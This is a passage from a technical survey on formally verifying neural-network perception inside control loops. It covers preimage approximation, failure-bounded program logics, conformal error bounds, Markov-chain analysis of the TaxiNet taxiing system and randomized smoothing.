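### Preconditions from activation patterns

A subset of the preimage can also be derived from the network's internal behaviour. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, start with one input that gives the desired output and record its full activation pattern. The network is linear for all inputs with that pattern, so the pattern and the output condition together define a convex region that serves as a precondition. They then drop ReLUs from the pattern as long as the verifier Reluplex can still prove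 the result. A second method learns patterns from data with a decision tree, then checks them.

Their worked example has two inputs, and its first hidden layer computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). If the first unit is on and the second is off, the network always chooses class 1. The precondition is therefore

> x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

The inferred property is a 90° wedge of the plane. The full preimage of class 1, computed from the weights, is a wedge of about 158°, so the inferred property covers 57% of it.

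Regions like this are easy to interpret, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that they often have "tiny support". A pattern that fixes every ReLU may hold only for the original input and a few near copies. Patterns at a single hidden layer cover more inputs, but each one can correspond to many separate regions of the input space, which makes it harder to relate to physical states. The tool paper *Prophecy* (2025) continues this work and includes a first investigation of vision-language models.

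### Deriving the desired output from the rest of the system

All these methods need a set of acceptable outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) derives this set from the controller and the vehicle's motion. It first checks that the system would be safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults unrelated to the network. It then computes the weakest assumption on the perception network that keeps the whole system safe.

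For the lane loop with wind and the invariant |d| ≤ 0.7, the weakest assumption is that the answer is +1 when d > 0.3 and −1 when d < −0.3. Either answer is safe between these limits. The two certified balls guaranteed exactly this, so deriving the assumption first would have shown that the exact preimage was unnecessary for this invariant.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the assumption to monitor the perception network's outputs at run time and to derive local specifications for training and testing, rather than proving that the network satisfies it. A monitor usually has no access to the true state, so it needs an assumption about outputs alone. If the lane car starts at the centre and there is no wind, it stays within 0.7 m of the centre as long as the numbers of +1 and −1 answers never differ by more than two, which a monitor can check by counting. With gusts of up to 0.1 m per pass, however,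 no sequence of five answers is safe, because the gusts can add up to 0.5 m and an odd number of moves leaves the car at least another 0.3 m off. A monitor for that loop would also need some measurement of the car's position.

### Why images are harder

Cutting the input ranges is impractical for images because the number of pieces grows so steeply with the number of pixels. Cutting at ReLUs avoids this growth because the work depends on how many ReLUs can switch. But most of them can switch when every pixel can take any value. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched only a small ball around one image, so the calculation again started from a data point. Even there, raising the radius from 0.08 to 0.09 reduced coverage from 75% to 16.5%. The 2024 version reached 75% at the larger radius by using each cut to tighten the bounds throughout the network.

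Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended the method to convolutional networks. Their tool, PREMAP2, chooses better cuts and draws new samples when a region has too few. They tested it on photographs of traffic signs in which a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours and the rest stayed fixed. The largest patch contains 108 of the image's 3,072 values. For a convolutional network with 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer alone, PREMAP2 covered 90% of the preimage within ten minutes in 70% of the cases. The original PREMAP did so in 36%, and ProbSpec, which cuts only at inputs, in 13%.

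Supersets can be too large to be useful. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with boxes when a network has many inputs. But a box around all images that a network labels "stop sign" would probably be the entire input cube, since almost any pixel can be dark in one such image and bright in another. INVPROP did help α,β-CROWN verify six more robustness queries on an object detector with 8,112 inputs, but each query concerned a region around a given image.

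A camera model would bring the number of inputs back down. The taxiing generator and its controller together have only four inputs, though the generator alone has 1,024 ReLUs, compared with 128 in the spacecraft controller. The resulting polytopes would constrain the state and the environment conditions together, for example through the inequality

> 0.4d + b ≥ 0.1, with |b| ≤ 0.05.

To get a precondition on the state alone, we substitute the worst value, b = −0.05, which gives d ≥ 0.375. We have to take the worst case over the whole union of polytopes, because taking it for each polytope separately can lose states that several polytopes cover only together, as happened with the three small balls at 0.1 m.

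## Assertions that hold with a stated probability

A Hoare triple fails if a single state in its precondition can lead to a wrong result, however rarely. If certificates cover almost all the states and conditions a program meets, we can keep the precondition and add a limit on the probability of failure.

*A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) gives proof rules for triples {P} c {Q} with a failure bound β. Such a triple means that, from every starting state satisfying P, the probability that the program c ends in a state violating Q is at most β. P and Q are ordinary assertions about single states, and only β involves probability. If c makes no random choices, β = 0 gives the ordinary triple.

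When two programs run in sequence, their failure bounds add:

```
first premise     {P} c1 {Q}       with failure at most β1
second premise    {Q} c2 {R}       with failure at most β2
-----------------------------------------------------------
conclusion        {P} c1; c2 {R}   with failure at most β1 + β2
```

This is sound because, from any state that satisfies P, c1 ends outside Q with probability at most β1, and we count all those runs as failures. Every other run enters c2 in a state that satisfies Q, from which c2 violates R with probability at most β2. The total probability of failure is therefore at most β1 + β2. The two failures need not be independent, because β2 applies to every state that satisfies Q. This is a form of the union bound, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

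Bounds also add when a proof joins two postconditions with "and". An if-statement needs only the larger of its branches' bounds, because only one branch runs. A loop with at most k passes has a bound of k times β. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) points out that this rule needs a fixed limit on the number of passes, so a failure bound must be given for a drive of stated length, whereas an ordinary invariant holds for any number of passes.

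### Estimating the bound from samples

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's answer is right for every state in a set C and all allowed environment conditions. A miss is a call to the network from a state outside C. Engineers draw 3,000 situations independently from those the car meets, measure its position in each, and find all 3,000 inside C. If the true miss rate were 0.001, the probability of such a clean sample would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.001. (A single miss in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.0016.)

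| Calls | Sum of the bounds | If calls were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

The failure bound reaches 1 after 1,000 calls and then gives no information, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second makes that many calls in 33 seconds. To get a bound of 1% for an hour of driving, the engineers would need about 32 million samples without a miss.

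The 0.001 bounds the chance of a miss on each future call, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the length of the drive. The 95% confidence level describes the sampling procedure. If the true miss rate were above 0.001, a sample with no misses would still turn up as much as 5% of the time. Every car that relied on the proof would then have the same wrong bound, and further driving would not average out the mistake. The triple should therefore include the 0.001, with the 95% stated next to the premise "the miss rate is at most 0.001".

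With the certificate, the sample only has to represent the car's positions, because the proof covers every allowed light level. The engineers could instead skip the verifier and check the network's answers in the same 3,000 situations. If all were right, they would get the same limit on the error rate, but it would not apply at dusk if all the photographs came from sunny days.

### Feedback changes which states occur

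A failure-bounded triple must hold from every state in its precondition, but a sample gives only an average over states. That average can be misleading when the network's outputs affect where the car goes next.

Take the steering network with a spike, whose estimate of the offset is exact except near 0.05 m, where it breaks its perception contract in a band 1.2 cm wide. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.7 m of the lane centre, the miss rate is 0.83%, which gives 3.3% over four calls. But the program corrects half of the estimated offset on each pass, so without wind the cars bunch up around the centre:

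| Call | Offsets of cars that have not yet failed | Share of all cars that fail on this call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | within 0.7 m | 0.8% |
| 2 | within 0.35 m | 1.7% |
| 3 | within 0.175 m | 3.3% |
| 4 | within 0.0875 m | 6.7% |

In total, 12.5% of the cars fail, almost four times the calculated bound. A car that starts at 0.4 m always fails on the fourth call. The sequencing rule is still sound, but its premises are false here because some states within 0.7 m always lead to failure.

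In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a more extreme case, in which a number x must stay at or above zero. According to the controller's model, an action u makes x rise at rate u. In reality, x falls at rate (1 + x)·u. They first collect data with the constant action u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. They then measure the model's largest error in each run and set the controller's safety margin to the level that 90% of runs stay below, about 1.34. With that margin, the controller switches to a positive u to keep x from falling below zero, but this drives x down and every run becomes unsafe. The error data were accurate for the old controller, but using them to set the margin changed the controller's actions.

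One solution is to collect new data after each change of margin and add an allowance for how much the next change could increase the error. This allowance grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be much larger than necessary for long runs.

### Bounds for every state in a cell

One way to deal with feedback is to prove a bound that holds in every state. A verifier with a camera model can prove that the network answers correctly for all states in a cell and all conditions in E. A miss can then occur only under conditions outside E. If such conditions have probability at most β wherever the car is, the triple holds with failure probability at most β, whichever cells the controller visits most.

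Engineers now have to sample light, weather and sensor noise, which steering affects much less than it affects position. Where these conditions depend on position, as with glare on a particular bend, β must be the value for the worst cell. If fog lasts for a whole drive, the program in the proof should draw the weather once, before the loop. β then counts once toward the bound for the drive, instead of once for every pass through the loop.

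Tests inside a cell are weaker than such a proof because they give only the cell's average. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that a controller changes how often states occur but not the distribution of errors in a given state. The controller may still visit one corner of a cell more often than the rest. The method accounts for this using the cell's width and a limit on how fast errors can change between neighbouring states. For the network with the spike, the estimate's error changes by up to 300 m per metre of offset, so even a cell 1 cm wide could add 3 m to the bound.

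### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose we have measured 99 errors and will measure one more. If all orderings of the 100 values are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 with probability 95%. In general, with n measured errors and an allowed failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The calculation needs no model of the camera or the network.

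Exchangeability means that all orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but consecutive frames from one drive usually do not, because neighbouring frames have similar errors.

The 95% is an average over both the sets of measurements and the new error. With 99 measurements, more than 5% of future errors exceed the bound for about 44% of sets. Using the 98th smallest error as the bound instead reduces that share to about 4%. A program proof needs this stricter version because the bound is already fixed when the program runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also state their guarantees with two probabilities, one over the set of measurements and one over the new error.

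*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) treats each complete run as one sample with a single error score, so the errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. With probability at least 1 − α, the error in a new run stays within the bound at every sampling time, and there is no need to sum failure probabilities over calls. The sampled runs already include the effects of feedback, as long as the new run uses the same controller and its initial state comes from the same distribution.

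Testing whole runs can give a useful bound on the failure rate even when adding up the failure rates of single calls does not. In the simulated aircraft landings used to refine perception contracts, about 14 estimates per landing violated the contract, so adding up the failure rates of individual estimates gives no useful bound. But all 30 landings were safe. If they were a random sample, the failure rate per landing is below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

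A guarantee for whole runs needs a different kind of triple, in which the program itself draws the starting state:

> {true} s := a random start; run the loop T times {the error stayed within the bound}, with failure at most α

The guarantee does not cover a car that always starts at 0.4 m, and it applies after another program only if that program leaves the car in states with the same distribution as the random starts.

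Geng and Waite get tighter bounds by dividing the state space into regions, an approach first presented in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025). For each region, they compute a conformal bound from each run's largest error in that region. The regions' allowed failure rates add up to α. They then use these bounds in a worst-case analysis of the car's motion to compute the states the car could reach.

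The method was tested on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from a picture, and the pictures were blurred to make the task harder. The bounds were computed from 1,500 runs of 90 steps. A separate conformal bound for each step would have needed at least 1,799 runs to give any finite result at 95%.

| Method | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
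|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best earlier method, bounds by time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

The extra precision takes much more computation because a set of states that crosses a region boundary splits into separate cases. Geng and Waite's controller never uses the bounds, so it avoids the circularity that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe.

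### Errors in rendered images

Conformal prediction can also test a camera model against photographs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantileGS*, bound the colour error of each pixel in images rendered from Gaussian splats, the kind of scene that AbstractSplat uses. They train a predictor of large errors, then correct it with photographs held back from training. The target was that 90% of pixels should stay within their bounds:

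| Set of scenes | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 69.6% | 89.6% |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 80.1% | 92.1% |
| LF | 96.3% | 96.4% |

The fidelity premise requires every pixel of an image to be within its bound. With exactly 90% coverage, a 100 × 100 image has 1,000 pixels outside their bounds on average. For the union bound to give 1% for the whole image, each pixel's probability of exceeding its bound could be at most one in a million. Scoring each photograph by its worst pixel and treating the photograph as one sample would be more useful for a proof, though a slightly misplaced edge could make that bound very loose.

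Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply separately to each view or to all pixels in a view. They also assume that pixel scores from old and new views are exchangeable, and note that using separate views does not establish this.

### Measured error rates in a taxiing model

Adding up failure bounds counts every mistake as a failure, even though an aircraft can recover from one wrong turn. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates the probability of harmful sequences of mistakes. It studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line.

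They divide the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, and use 11,108 labelled images to measure how often each true range leads to each estimate. For the heading, the results are:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

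The first two steps show how mistakes combine. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. By the published rates, the program steers it right with probability 27%, mostly because the network reports a left heading. If that happens, the aircraft points right, and the program steers right again with probability 3.7%, which the model counts as turning too far. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure probability of about 1% after two actions.

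Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a run-time guard, which uses the values of the network's neurons to detect images that the network is likely to get wrong. About 82% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, stopping after a set number of failures in a row. When calculated with the rates for images that pass, the two-step failure probability falls to about 0.4%.

The calculation allows for feedback between the ranges, because each range has its own error rates. But it assumes that every image is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. If a worn marking causes network errors for several frames, two wrong turns in a row are much more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. With a limit of ten failures, the model gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million that the guard rejects all ten images, but fog could affect all ten. *Scenario-based Compositional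 Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by using a separate table of error rates for each environment condition. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* treats the same network's estimates as arbitrary, so it needs no error rates.

The rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities. Within two hours, they could do this only for horizons of up to 4 steps, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", but by the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean samples, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

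### Randomized smoothing

In the examples so far, the certificate was exact or absent. Randomized smoothing produces a certificate that is itself statistical. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network f on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. Let h be the ideal version of this vote, with infinitely many copies. If one answer has probability at least p at x0, and p is above one half, then h gives that answer at every input within Euclidean distance R of x0:

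> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This formula comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

When the input moves by a distance r, its noisy copies move with it. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of the centre. Moving by r brings the centre r/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, and the share of copies with the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This share reaches one half when r = R. The two-pixel network has a straight boundary, so the formula for R is exact. At (0.7, 0.3), R is 0.283 for any σ, which is the Euclidean distance to the nearest tie.

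In practice, p is estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. Using 100,000 copies increases the radius only to 1.9.

The certificate covers the vote h, not the original network f. If f is wrong at x0 but right on most noisy copies of it, h can still have a large certified radius around x0. The program therefore has to call h instead of f, which means running f many times for each image.

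A vote with finitely many copies can also differ from h. At the edge of the certified ball, the right answer may have a probability of only one half, so the vote could be a coin toss. The precondition has to stop short of the edge. At distance 0.4 in the example, the right answer still has a probability of at least 0.68, and a vote among 100 copies goes wrong less than once in 1,000 times:

> {‖x − x0‖₂ ≤ 0.4} y := vote(x) {y = c}, with failure at most 0.001

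This bound holds for every input that satisfies the precondition, as the rules of Barthe and colleagues require. It also holds with feedback, because the program draws the noise itself. But the failure probabilities still add up in the union bound, so a long drive needs more copies per vote.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites two extensions of the method to image transformations. Certifying robustness to camera motion involves adding the random noise to the camera's position instead of the pixels, which gives a radius in metres. With σ = 0.5 m and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 m. The derivation requires that two successive movements have the same effect on the image as a single movement by their sum.

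The two-pixel camera meets this condition, because moving it by κ metres adds 0.2κ to one pixel and subtracts 0.2κ from the other. At an offset of 1 m, the certified radius is exactly 1 m for any σ. One photograph therefore covers every offset between 0 and 2 m at that brightness, including offsets near the centre that the pixel balls did not cover.

With a real camera, the program would have to draw the scene from many nearby positions for each image it receives, which requires the depth of every visible point. It would also have to fill the gaps where the shifted images show surfaces hidden in the original, just as it would have to fill the missing strip at the edge when a camera turns.
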